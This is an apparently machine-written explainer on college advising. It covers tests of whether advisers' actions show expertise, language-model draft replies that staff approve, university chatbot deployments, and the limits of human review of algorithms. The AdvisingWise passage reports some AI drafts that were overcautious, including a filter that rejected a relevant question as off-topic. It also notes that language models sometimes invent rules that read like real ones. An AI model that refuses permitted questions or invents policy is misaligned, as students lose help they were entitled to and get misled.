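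Each side of the last formula is an uplift. Suppose a schedule with nearby classrooms raises the chance of good grades from 50% to 75% for students who cannot walk far, and from 70% to 71% for similar students who can, and advisers recommend it to 90% of students who say they cannot walk far and 5% of the others. All three conditions then hold. If advisers recommended the schedule to everyone, the action would not be targeted. If the schedule raised every student's chance by 25 percentage points, it would not matter which students got it, so the adviser's knowledge would add nothing.

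The result also depends on how the log describes the action. If an adviser tailors a schedule to each student but the log records every case as "recommended a schedule", her work fails the second condition, however skilful it is.

### Why records alone cannot prove expertise

A college's records contain *X*, *A* and *Y* but not *U*. Schechtman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of these records can establish that an action was expertly targeted. They prove this by constructing two different processes that produce identical records. The following example shows the construction with suitable numbers.

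A perceptive adviser has 800 students, 400 of whom have a hidden need that her action meets. She recognises and acts for all 400, and they all do well. She also acts for 200 of her other students, and 100 of them do well. At another college, an adviser who knows only what is in the database acts for 600 of his 800 students, chosen at random, and 500 of them do well. At both colleges, no student does well without the action.

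Both sets of records show 500 students who got the action and did well, 100 who got it and did badly, and 200 who did not get it and did badly. Nobody could tell from these figures which college had the perceptive adviser.

Researchers can run a weaker test, which checks whether the action *A* and the outcome *Y* are related among students with the same *X*. If advisers are targeting their actions expertly, the two must be related, unless the benefit of the action exactly cancels out the disadvantage of the students who get it, which would be rare. But a relation does not prove expertise. It means only that the action changes some students' outcomes, or that hidden context influences who gets it, or both.

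### Swapping actions between similar students

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) published a test for this kind of relation in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They designed it to find out whether people's predictions contain information that is missing from an algorithm's data. Schechtman and colleagues put advisers' actions in the place of the predictions. The test works as follows:

1. Pair students who are enrolled in the same term and have nearly identical *X*.
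2. Count the mismatches in the real records. A mismatch is a student who got the action and did badly, or who did not get it and did well. (The paper uses Σ(*a* − *y*)², which gives the same count when both variables are 0 or 1.)
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two students' actions but leave their outcomes alone.
4. Count the mismatches again.
5. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times. If the swapped records almost always have more mismatches than the real ones, the advisers' actions contained information about outcomes that was not in *X*.

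Here are two invented pairs:

| Pair | Student | Adviser took the action | Good grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Ben | No | No |
| 2 | Carla | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Dan | No | No |

The real records have no mismatches. Swapping one pair produces two, and swapping both produces four. Both coins will land tails a quarter of the time, which leaves the records unchanged, so two pairs are far too few to rule out luck. With ten pairs like these, the chance of no swaps would be about one in a thousand. A pair is informative only if its two students differ in both action and outcome, which makes rare actions hard to test.

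The team also ran the test in reverse to find actions linked to bad outcomes. They tested each of the 20 actions in both directions against two outcomes, a term grade average of at least 3.5 and enrolment in the next term. After they corrected for the number of tests, five actions had a significant result. The table gives the number of pairs that could affect each result, out of 800 for grades and 700 for enrolment.

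| Action (times recorded) | Outcome | Student who got the action did better | Student who got the action did worse | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan (1,810) | Grades | 70 pairs | 41 pairs | 0.040 |
| Recommend a schedule (1,601) | Enrolment | 24 pairs | 8 pairs | 0.040 |
| Ask the student to book an appointment (1,035) | Grades | 45 pairs | 76 pairs | 0.040 |
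| Warn about progress towards the degree (666) | Grades | 35 pairs | 63 pairs | 0.050 |
| Correct a schedule (503) | Grades | 32 pairs | 55 pairs | 0.050 |

### What the 67% means

These five types account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the analysis, or 67%. The paper's abstract describes two out of three interventions as "plausibly 'expertly targeted'". The 67% includes every intervention of a type that meets a necessary condition for expertise. The study did not show that each of these interventions was expert, and even a type that advisers often use with great skill will include many routine cases.

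The biggest weakness is that the team included in *X* only facts from when students joined the study, such as school grades, test scores, age, gender and expected family contribution. Georgia State's alert system also uses data that arrive during the course. Suppose the system flags a student for a low mark in week 5 and the adviser warns him about his progress, as the software recommends. If he ends the term with poor grades, the warning predicted his outcome better than the data in *X* did, and it counts as possible evidence of expertise. An adviser could therefore pass this test by following every alert without thinking. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the risk scores, and that they left out data that change from term to term because the test was not designed for such data.

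Three of the five actions are linked to lower grades, but they did not necessarily harm students. Suppose an adviser helps students who have a hidden problem, and raises their chance of good grades from 30% to 45%. Each helped student is paired with one who looks the same in the database but has no such problem and a 60% chance of good grades. In 100 pairs, the helped student will do better in about 18 and worse in about 33, although the help worked. Bad advice could produce the same pattern, so the test cannot tell the two apart. The comments make hidden problems a more likely explanation, because advisers often mention signs of trouble such as missed appointments or difficulty in a course.

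Students' own requests probably explain the result for recommended schedules. A student who asks which courses to take next term is usually planning to come back, whatever the adviser recommends. In all 243 comments that gave a reason for recommending a schedule, the reason was that the student had asked to discuss it. The team did find 81 cases in which the adviser had clearly tailored the schedule to the student, so the content of the advice may reflect expertise that the test did not measure.

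The result for degree plans is also doubtful. An earlier version of the paper labelled this action "Other" and argued that it was an especially plausible case of expertise because advisers would choose it for unusual needs. The latest version identifies it as developing or reviewing a degree plan, a routine part of advising, so the argument no longer applies. Only six comments give a reason for the action. The link with grades was significant only when the team defined good grades as 3.5 or above, not at any of the five other cut-offs they tried. Without degree plans and recommended schedules, the share falls from 67% to 26%.

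The links for appointments and progress warnings held at every cut-off. But the results for progress warnings and schedule corrections were no longer significant when the team added back students whose transfer status was unknown. The team also repeated the tests without one adviser whose records were unreliable, and reported that the results did not change. In their table, however, the result for recommended schedules is no longer significant (*p* = 0.16). The grade results in that table match the original ones to six decimal places, which is very unlikely for a randomised test on fewer students and may be a copying error.

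### What the advisers wrote

The comments are better evidence that advisers use information the database lacks. They describe two similar requests to put off mathematics, in which the adviser's response depended on the student's reasons. One student was uncomfortable in a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed because the student had already managed two summer classes. Another student wanted to skip mathematics for a term, saying only that they needed a "break". The adviser pressed them to take the course because they were short of credits.

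Other comments mention a student who was at college mainly because of pressure from their father, one with no permanent home, and one who had not attended all term because they had no books. The first student's adviser decided to look for classes that would inspire them.

Schechtman and colleagues describe a "long tail" of reasons, meaning that many different circumstances each come up only a few times. Of 37 reasons for correcting a schedule, 18 concerned a course load that was too heavy or too light, and 11 concerned a problem with a particular course. The rest involved earlier credits, scholarships and students' requests. A model with one or two added variables would therefore still miss many of the reasons advisers act on.

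Appointment software could easily record some of this context. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking a student to book an appointment, 109 were low engagement, which mostly meant the student had missed an appointment or never made one.

For comparison, the team read comments on three actions with no significant result. When advisers counselled students on money problems, it was mostly because of unpaid bills and similar holds on registration, which the university's own systems could have identified. But their reasons for telling students to rebalance their courses were much like those for correcting a schedule. The test therefore does not neatly separate skilled actions from routine ones, perhaps because advisers used overlapping labels.

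The team also found a reason for correcting a schedule in the comments on only 36 of 756 meetings, about 5%. Advisers may be more likely to write down a reason when a case is unusual, which would make their work look more tailored to individual students than it was.

One of the five advisers used a standard template in 647 of 849 comments, or 76%. Many of these had space for additional remarks, but only 44 dealt with a concern specific to the student. The table shows how often certain topics came up in the comments of the three advisers who wrote enough for a comparison.

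| Topic, per 100 comments | Adviser 1 (template) | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course schedules | 89 | 93 | 62 |
| Steering the student's programme of study | 14 | 14 | 33 |
| The student's mood or behaviour | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| The software's markers or warnings | 59 | under 1 | 1 |

Only Adviser 1 regularly mentioned the software, and did so as part of the template. The comments are therefore very weak evidence about whether the other advisers used the predictions. Using the template does not prove that Adviser 1 gave poor advice. It prompted a check of each student's degree requirements, which a more conversational adviser might forget.

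An earlier version of the paper suggested that Adviser 3's broader, more personal style was better for students. It estimated the largest gain in graduation rates for this adviser's students, but the differences between advisers were not significant. The latest version omits this comparison, although the abstract published in November 2025 still says that one style "is associated with improved graduation rates". This is too little evidence to guide how colleges choose or train advisers, because only one adviser had this style and the study did not assign students to advisers at random, so their students may have differed from the start.

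### Discretion or consistent rules

Georgia State gives its advisers a great deal of discretion. The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office* reports that the system triggers more than 100,000 alerts a year and sends each one first to the student's own adviser, who decides whether to call, meet, text or send a routine email. "AI never responds to alerts," said Timothy Renick, who directs the university's National Institute for Student Success.

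The drawback is that the help a student gets may depend on which adviser they have. A student with an unstable home might have told Adviser 3 about it but never raised it with Adviser 1. Requiring every adviser to ask about housing and money would treat students more equally, and the college could check whether advisers did so.

People also overestimate their ability to judge when to depart from a rule. In American courts, judges often see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Like advisers, the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but it did not improve their decisions.

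Discretion can also introduce bias. Schechtman and colleagues cite a study from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to override a low risk score for Black defendants than for White ones. But they also cite research on calls reporting child maltreatment, where staff who adjusted their response to risk scores helped narrow racial gaps. The effect of discretion on fairness seems to vary with the setting and the people, so a college cannot assume it will work in students' favour.

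The earlier version of *Discretion in the Loop* found that knowing a student's race did not improve predictions of which of the five actions an adviser would record. That is reassuring, but the result covers only the type of action, not what the adviser recommended.

The evidence on judges may not apply to advising. Bail decisions depend mainly on predicting what a defendant will do, and algorithms are often good at prediction. *Human versus Machine*, a study of a national college advising programme, compared advisers with an algorithm at predicting the quality of the colleges in which high-achieving, lower-income students would enrol. The advisers were slightly more accurate, but their advantage was concentrated among some of the students. More importantly, advisers must also choose between kinds of help, and Liu and colleagues showed that an accurate prediction may not be enough to make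 that choice.

Rules therefore make sense for the parts of advising where students have similar needs, and discretion makes sense for the rest. A college could require advisers to contact every flagged student within five days and check degree requirements at every meeting, but let them decide what to recommend. An adviser who decides not to contact a flagged student could record a short reason. The college could then compare the outcomes of these students with those of similar students whom advisers did contact. To be sure that contact caused any difference, it would need to assign some students at random, because advisers presumably skip the students they expect to be fine.

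### What could become data, and at what cost

Some of what advisers know could go into a model without much harm. Missed appointments, placement test results and credits from other colleges are ordinary administrative facts that the database lacks because they arrive late or sit in another system. The main drawback of adding them would be the cost, but the alerts would become more useful to advisers, who currently have to fill these gaps themselves.

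Students' plans are harder to record. A college could ask students every term whether they are thinking of transferring or changing subject, but the answers would soon be out of date. Some students would also be less honest on a form than in a conversation, especially if they knew the answer would raise their risk score.

Information about health, housing and family is the most sensitive, and collecting it might not improve predictions much. Suppose six of a university's 10,000 students have a particular family problem each year. After five years, 30 students would have given up some privacy, and the model would have only 30 cases to learn from. If 15 of them left the university, the true leaving rate for students with this problem could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

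Colleges can sometimes record what a student needs without recording why. Scheduling software needs a record that the student at Georgia State must have classrooms close together, but it does not need a diagnosis. This will not work for a student with no permanent home, because a useful record would have to reveal the student's housing situation.

Even ordinary meeting notes can be read by people a student does not expect. Researchers at Princeton and Columbia read the Georgia State comments under a data agreement, with students' identities removed, and both universities' ethics boards exempted the study from further review. To protect students, the researchers paraphrased comments where necessary and changed gendered pronouns. A risk model, by contrast, would attach such information to a named student and could affect how other staff treat that student. Students who learned that their conversations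 fed into a score might tell their advisers less, and advisers would then lose some of the knowledge that makes their judgement useful.

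## Replies drafted by language models and approved by staff

Students often mention details in emails that no risk model has in its data. The Georgia State student who could not walk far, for example, could have said so when asking which courses to take. A language model can use such details because it works with text. It can also write the reply, summarise the case or, when connected to other software, carry out a task such as referring the student to another office. Developers use the term "agent" for a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out such steps.

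An adviser can check a language model's reply about course credit against the handbook, whereas nobody can tell from one student's outcome whether a risk score of 0.42 was right. The reply needs checking because language models sometimes invent rules that read just like real ones. Some developers therefore have an adviser approve each reply before the student sees it.

### From a student's question to an approved reply

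Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *AdvisingWise*, describe a system of this kind that they built at Tufts University for master's students in computer science. One of the questions they tested AdvisingWise with was "What should I do next if I receive a C+ in my Networks course?" A question like this goes through five steps:

1. **Rewriting.** The software saves any facts in the student's message, such as courses already taken, to a profile. It then rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the earlier conversation, and filters out questions that have nothing to do with advising.
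2. **Searching.** One agent identifies what information is missing and another retrieves it. They always start with the university's own documents. After that they can search a course database or the web, or ask the student a question. They stop after four rounds at most.
3. **Drafting.** A language model writes a reply based only on the retrieved material and the student's profile.
4. **Checking.** Another agent compares the draft with the documents and flags it for revision if the facts or citations do not hold up.
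5. **Approval.** The adviser sees the draft, a one-line summary and a list of sources with page numbers or links. If the documents did not fully answer the question, a note that only the adviser can see explains what is missing. The adviser then edits the draft or approves it as it is.

The handbook had relevant rules but no direct answer to the C+ question, so the draft used words such as "may" and included an acknowledgement of uncertainty.

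To test the drafts, the team had a language model write 100 questions, sampled 20 and asked one advising expert to rate the replies. The expert could judge 19 of them and gave 16 a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. With so few replies, the true share that would score this well could be from about 60% to 95%, and the team had deliberately sampled more of the questions that the handbook answers. Two of the three poor replies were overcautious, one of them because the filter had rejected a relevant question as off-topic. The third gave misleading information, although it included a note that the answer was uncertain.

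Jiang and colleagues also claim that their search method performed "three times better" than a simpler one. GPT-4o judged the comparison and preferred their method six times and the simpler one twice. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about three times in ten. The reference answers GPT-4o used also seem to have been AdvisingWise's own replies, which would favour that system.

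### What eight advisers made of the drafts

Eight advisers from the department, four professional staff and four teaching staff, each spent about an hour with the team. They reviewed draft replies to four prepared questions, rating how accurate each draft seemed and how willing they would be to leave such a question to the tool.

| Student's question | What the handbook offers | How accurate the draft seemed | Willing to delegate |
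|---|---|---|---|
| Does a work placement earn credit? | A direct answer | All eight thought it highly accurate | 7 of 8 |
| What should I do after a C+ in Networks? | General rules only | Opinions were divided | Fewer than half |
| Can I switch a course from audit to credit in mid-semester? | Nothing | Most trusted it because it admitted the gap | 5 of 8 |
| Which core areas have I not yet covered? | Depends on the student's record | Mostly 4 or 5 out of 5 | 5 of 8 |

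The C+ question is the most revealing because the grade meant that the student had failed the course. Most advisers were neutral about delegating it or opposed to it. According to Jiang and colleagues, this was mainly because advisers wanted to deal with something so serious in person, not because they thought the draft was poor. One adviser would have started by asking whether the student was all right, while another wanted the message to sound more urgent. Which reply is better depends on why the student failed, and the draft did not include a question about that.

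Overall, five advisers gave AdvisingWise 4 out of 5 and the other three gave it 3. Four said their concerns about AI had eased, though one said only "slightly", and two said their concerns remained. Before the demonstration, the advisers had rated how useful AI chatbots were for advising in general. Four gave AdvisingWise a higher score than they had given chatbots, two gave it a lower score and two gave it the same score. The two questions were not identical, but the results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests.

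The sample was tiny and came from one department, the people who showed advisers the tool had also built it, and no real student was waiting for an answer. Several advisers pointed out that the rules for a master's degree are fairly standard, whereas undergraduates need more personal advice. One worried that routine questions bring in undergraduates who would not otherwise come, and called advising "the only mechanism we have" to get them to talk to staff. If so, a tool that answers routine questions well could still deprive advisers of some useful conversations.

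### Whether checking saves time

An obvious objection is that an adviser who has to check every draft might as well write the reply. Let *w* be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, *r* the time it takes to check a draft, and *e* the share of drafts that the adviser has to throw away and rewrite. Checking saves time only if:

*r* + *e* × *w* < *w*

In the expert's test, 3 of 19 replies were poor, so *e* is about 0.16 and *r* must be less than 84% of *w*. One adviser in the study said a question about a deadline takes 30 seconds to answer. The adviser would have to check a draft reply in about 25 seconds, which leaves little time to open a source. If a question takes ten minutes to look up, the adviser can spend up to eight minutes checking the draft and still save time.

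Drafts therefore save the most time when the adviser does not already know the answer, but mistakes are also hardest to notice then. The teaching staff in the study often did not know the university's rules, so Jiang and colleagues could measure only whether a draft seemed accurate to the staff. Linked sources help if the adviser reads them.

Mistakes that get through can also take a long time to fix. One adviser said that a tool with 99% accuracy would be "completely useless" because sorting out the remaining 1% would take so long. If each good draft saves two minutes, 99 of them save 198 minutes, so the tool would waste time overall only if the one bad reply took more than three hours to fix. A reply that led a student to take the wrong course could take that long, but one that gave a wrong room number is unlikely to. The study did not time anyone, so it does not show whether the adviser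 was right.

### GPT-4's suggestions for a major

A draft could also change what the adviser thinks. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, tested this at the University of California, Berkeley, on a harder task than answering policy questions. They asked 33 students who had not yet chosen a major about their interests, favourite courses and career plans. GPT-4 then recommended one of 111 majors for each student. Twenty-five advisers did the same, some before they saw GPT-4's answer and some after.

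GPT-4 and the adviser chose the same major for 11 of the 33 students. Many of the other pairs were close, such as bioengineering and molecular biology. Nobody measured how often two advisers would agree, so it is hard to say whether a third is low. Advisers rated GPT-4's recommendations and reasoning 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and its answers to students' own questions 3.8. One adviser wrote that bioengineering had "totally slipped my mind". The high ratings despite frequent disagreement suggest that a language model can produce a good argument for a major the adviser would not have picked. That is useful for widening a student's options, but risky if the student treats the first suggestion as the answer.

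GPT-4 also tended to recommend the same popular subject, computer science, which it suggested to 10 students. Advisers suggested it to three students, and a joint programme in electrical engineering, computer science and business to three more. One adviser objected that computer science was already oversubscribed. The most common criticisms were that the advice lacked nuance and that an adviser would have asked the student more questions first.

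The two researchers then added each student's gender and ethnicity, and whether a parent had worked in science or technology. Ten of the 33 recommendations changed, although overall agreement with advisers did not. For one Black student, the recommendation changed from history to African American studies. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Still, a university should run this test before it gives a tool access to such data.

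Advisers agreed with GPT-4's suggestion in 38% of cases when they saw it before choosing, and in 29% when they chose first. Lekan and Pardos correctly conclude that the suggestion had no statistically significant influence, but with 16 or 17 students in each group, this result is not very informative. The data are consistent with anything from a fall in agreement of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 40, so seeing the suggestion first may well have influenced advisers.

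### Tests with newer models

Lekan and Pardos used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and AdvisingWise ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so the error rates in these studies are probably out of date. Advisers' reluctance to delegate the C+ question may last longer, because it was not mainly about errors.

Research on advising has been slow to adopt newer language models. *hoBIT* (2026), which describes an advising chatbot tested with Korean-language models, still uses GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Its results also point to search failures that a better drafting model cannot fix. In the strongest set-up, the search ranked the right material first about 58% of the time and in the top ten about 80% of the time. If the search misses the relevant rule, the draft may cite real documents and still be wrong, and an adviser who checks only the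 cited pages will not notice.

*Carolina Guide* (2026) reports better searches by an assistant for questions about university policy, which found relevant material 98.9% of the time and never cited an invented source. These are the developers' own results from a limited evaluation. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested several models on questions about postponing exams, and the top three differed from each other by less than the same model did from one run to the next. The assistant did well where the policy was clear but had trouble with questions outside its scope. A university choosing between good models may therefore benefit more from making its policy pages clearer than from picking a particular model.

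These studies tested whether the software finds and reports the right information. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which advisers approve a current model's replies to real students and researchers record how long the advisers take and what errors they miss.

### What institutions have deployed

Colleges often let the software reply to students without approval and leave staff to handle the rest. The University of Hawaiʻi has chatbots on all ten campuses that automatically text students to ask how they are, answer their questions and refer them to services. Staff follow up when the system flags a student. Maui Now's *ʻThanks dawg’* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025 the chatbots answered 4,294 questions without staff, made 5,554 automatic referrals and flagged 2,533 students. University officials said this saved about 357 hours.

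That works out at almost exactly five minutes per question, so the university probably multiplied the number of questions by an assumed time. The claimed saving also leaves out the work the chatbots created. Maui Now's *AI chatbots help UH students reach academic success* (2026) reports that in the first months of 2026 the chatbots answered just over 1,900 questions, saving a claimed 165 hours, and flagged 1,924 students. If staff spent more than about five minutes on each flagged student, the follow-up took more time than the chatbots saved. It may still have been a good use of staff time, since some of those students presumably needed help.

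Vendors' figures need even more caution. A white paper promoted in Campus Technology's *From Calls to Clicks* (2026) claims that the University of Houston's assistant handled more than 9,000 conversations in its first semester, resolved 82% of them and cut calls about financial aid by 28%. A conversation can look resolved because the student gave up, and calls can fall for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Campus Technology's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) promotes a similar account of St. Petersburg College in Florida, where several AI agents answer students after hours, when staff are unlikely to be there to approve the replies.

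Some colleges limit the software by topic. Wake Tech, a community college in North Carolina, uses 21 AI agents, but people still make decisions about exceptions, student wellbeing and anything that calls for empathy, according to The EDU Ledger's *Wake Tech Uses 21 AI Agents to Handle Enrollment Growth Without Layoffs* (2026). At Montclair State University in New Jersey, a chatbot helps students explore majors, but its creator told the campus newspaper that it will not give actual academic advice (The Montclarion, *Major Mentor*). This limit may be hard to keep, because the chatbot also covers restrictions on who can enter a programme, which a student could easily take as advice. Fort Lewis College's *Can AI Improve College Advising for Student Success* describes a pilot in Colorado that is limited to common questions from students in the college's largest major.

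Other tools assist the adviser. BYU-Idaho's *Using AI to Make Academic Advising More Personal* (2026) describes how the adviser Amy Staiger uses one. She asks students for permission, shares her screen and types in their interests as they talk. The tool summarises the conversation and suggests careers, majors and courses. Staiger then asks the student, "What did it get wrong?" This is a better check than having an adviser approve a draft alone, because the student knows things the adviser does not. Staiger hopes student employees will use the tool by next year, but they will have less experience to draw on when it is wrong.

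Terra Dotta (2026), which sells software for study-abroad offices, says that more than two dozen institutions use its agent to answer students' questions. The agent also drafts emails and outreach messages. Staff choose which documents it can use and what instructions it follows, but the announcement does not specify whether they must approve each message.

None of these accounts reports staff cuts or a serious error. This is weak reassurance, because most of the information comes from the institutions and vendors themselves, and a wrong answer that goes straight to a student may never be noticed. Wake Tech says it has handled rapid growth without layoffs, but a college can also save money by not hiring as student numbers rise. Machajewski (2026), in *Horses, Not Replacements*, warns that institutions may use the time saved to give each adviser more students. He also reports that the University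 of Illinois Chicago dropped Socrates, a chatbot it built in 2019 with older technology, because it was expensive and the university had not planned for its upkeep.

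## When human review works as a safeguard and when it fails

Human review protects students only if the reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one and has the power to change it. Universities often answer worries about automated student support by pointing out that a person checks the software's work. At Nottingham Trent, for example, a tutor can stop an email before it goes out. But an institution can easily make someone a reviewer without giving them the skill or authority the job requires.

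### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software flags the chemistry student for not logging in, and an adviser has to confirm the flag before anyone contacts him. If she sees only the data the model used, she can do little more than repeat its calculation, probably less accurately. She can do better if she knows about his department's new site. She needs time to find this out, and the authority to cancel the flag without her manager counting it as a missed task. She also needs to learn later which of the students she cleared stayed and which left, or she may make the same mistake for years.

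Review time is easy to underestimate. At five minutes each, the 1,950 flags at the hypothetical university of 10,000 students would take 162.5 hours to review, about a month of full-time work. The table shows the possible results if the reviewers are fairly good, clearing half of the false alarms and wrongly clearing one in ten of the flagged students who would leave.

| | Before review | After review |
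|---|---|---|
| Students on the list | 1,950 | 1,215 |
| Leavers on the list | 600 | 540 |
| False alarms on the list | 1,350 | 675 |
| Precision | 31% | 44% |
| Leavers not on the list | 400 | 460 |

Review takes 735 students off the list, so it saves staff time only if contacting a student takes more than about 13 minutes (162.5 hours of review divided by 735 students). A meeting may take that long, but an email doesn't. The reason to review the list before sending emails has to be that they can upset or mislead students.

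Reviewing flags can't help the 400 students the system missed, because reviewers never see them. Checking all 8,050 unflagged students at the same speed would take about 670 hours, and only one in 20 of them would leave. A university needs a second route to support for these students, such as referrals from tutors or from the students themselves. If this route brought in 200 unflagged students and 30% of them would otherwise have left, it would reach 60 leavers, only enough to offset the 60 that reviewers wrongly cleared.

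### Automation bias and its opposite

People who check a system's output tend to accept it too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result. A commission error means following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an adviser calls a student about missed classes despite a note on the record that the student is in hospital. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an adviser might read a desperate email from a student and do nothing because the student's rating is green.

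Reviewers can also dismiss good advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarises research on people, notes that false alarms often cause this. In the example above, more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, so an adviser could reasonably stop trusting them and start dismissing them unread, which would make her review no better a safeguard than approving every flag.

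Researchers measure automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement for wrong advice, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI. A university also needs to know how often advice leads people to correct a wrong judgement. Suppose that in 100 cases a risk score leads an adviser to change six correct judgements to wrong ones and 15 wrong judgements to correct ones. She shows automation bias, but she makes nine fewer mistakes than she would without the score.

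### What the experiments found

In experiments published in 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked participants to assess criminal defendants from descriptions, with or without a risk score. Green writes that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are usually wrong about when to depart from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not improve accuracy in this work, but Green's account is firsthand. Participants also used the scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Schechtman and colleagues call this selective adherence and note that it often amplified existing biases.

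The same thing could happen in advising. Two students might both have a score of 0.42, and an adviser might call one and decide the other will be fine. If race influences her choices, her review introduces a bias where the scores treated the two students alike. However, the experiments resemble advising only loosely. The participants were not professionals deciding real cases and could not ask the defendant anything, whereas an adviser can call the student.

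Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A field study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), covers a period when some of these scores were wrong because the system had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. Green's review acknowledges that staff overrode many of the errors. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they had access to the correct information in the county's data systems and enough autonomy to use it.

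The staff in this study were trained and handled real cases, with information that the score lacked, so it is good evidence that review can work under those conditions. But they could also look up the mistake. An adviser can do the same with a wrong attendance record, but has no record to check if the model gives too much weight to a student's postcode. Police in London did much worse when judging matches from a live facial recognition system. Green cites a study in which they judged matches correct three times as often as they really were.

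The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The task is not much like a conversation with a student, but it is quite like approving drafts, where an adviser may be able to approve an email with one click but have to write a new one if she rejects it.

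*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered first, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Because the rates differed so much on the same task, it is risky to apply either one to advisers. The experiment also measured only commission errors, so it doesn't show how often advisers overlook students the system hasn't flagged.

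Developers could try to reduce over-reliance by having the system withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this helped overall but led clinicians to miss more cases. An adviser who sees a blank where the score should be might likewise assume that nothing is wrong. Displaying "not enough data to judge" and asking the adviser to check would be safer.

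The laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, who the survey suggests had little incentive to check the advice properly. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic work, which included all four studies that found no bias.

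An adviser has good reason to check a single draft about a student she knows well. If she has two hundred drafts to approve in a morning, she is much more like the online participants. It is less clear whether time pressure alone makes people more compliant. Schechtman and colleagues cite a study that found people relied more on an algorithm when they had to decide quickly, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as mixed.

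### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give agencies and vendors a reason to adopt faulty tools and let them blame front-line staff for the harm.

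A university could easily keep a flawed model because staff review its predictions. Suppose managers learn that a model underestimates the risk that part-time students will leave, but they keep it because advisers make the final decision. When a part-time student leaves without anyone having called, the adviser has to explain why. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, made a similar point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

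Green proposes that an agency should justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green does not want to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests, at least for work like advising. Much of it comes from courts, the police and online participants, whereas the Allegheny staff corrected many errors because they had better information than the score was based on. Advisers often have such information too, but nobody has measured how well they use it to correct risk scores. These differences therefore support Green's demand for evidence more than they refute his argument.

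The value of human review also depends on the alternative. Green's evidence shows that adding a reviewer may not repair a bad model, but it doesn't show that decisions would be better without the reviewer. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would have done better to follow the algorithm. In advising, the software often cannot choose the right kind of help, so removing the adviser would leave nobody to choose it.

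Another objection to Green's approach is the time and money it would take. He is mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions, and requiring a public review before a university could send deadline reminders would be excessive. His approach makes more sense for scores that affect a student's place, funding or progress to the next year. Even for less serious uses, a university should be able to say what it would do if it found that its reviewers approved everything.

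### Ways to organise the review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three roles for people. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the system's goals and reviews overall results. The table compares more specific designs for the 1,950 flags, using rough assumptions for the times.

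| Design | Staff time | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each message before it goes out (5 minutes each) | 162.5 hours | Can stop a wrong message before the student sees it | Reviewers may start approving without reading |
| Check a random 200 messages afterwards (5 minutes each) | 17 hours | Shows how often the system is wrong, and why | The messages have already gone out |
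| Give a written reason for each overruling (1 minute each for 735 students) | 12 hours on top of approval | Creates a record to compare with later outcomes | Agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing |
| Judge the case before seeing the score (3 more minutes each) | 97.5 hours on top of approval | Reduces over-reliance | Too slow for long lists |
| Send low-stakes messages automatically | None | Leaves time for harder cases | Errors can continue unnoticed |

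Requiring advisers to give a reason every time they overrule a score could weaken the review. In the labelling experiment, people let more errors through when correcting them took extra work, as filling in a compulsory form would. A university could ask for a short reason whether advisers accept or overrule the score, or for every overruling and a random selection of approvals. It would then learn whether advisers who agreed with the score had looked at anything else.

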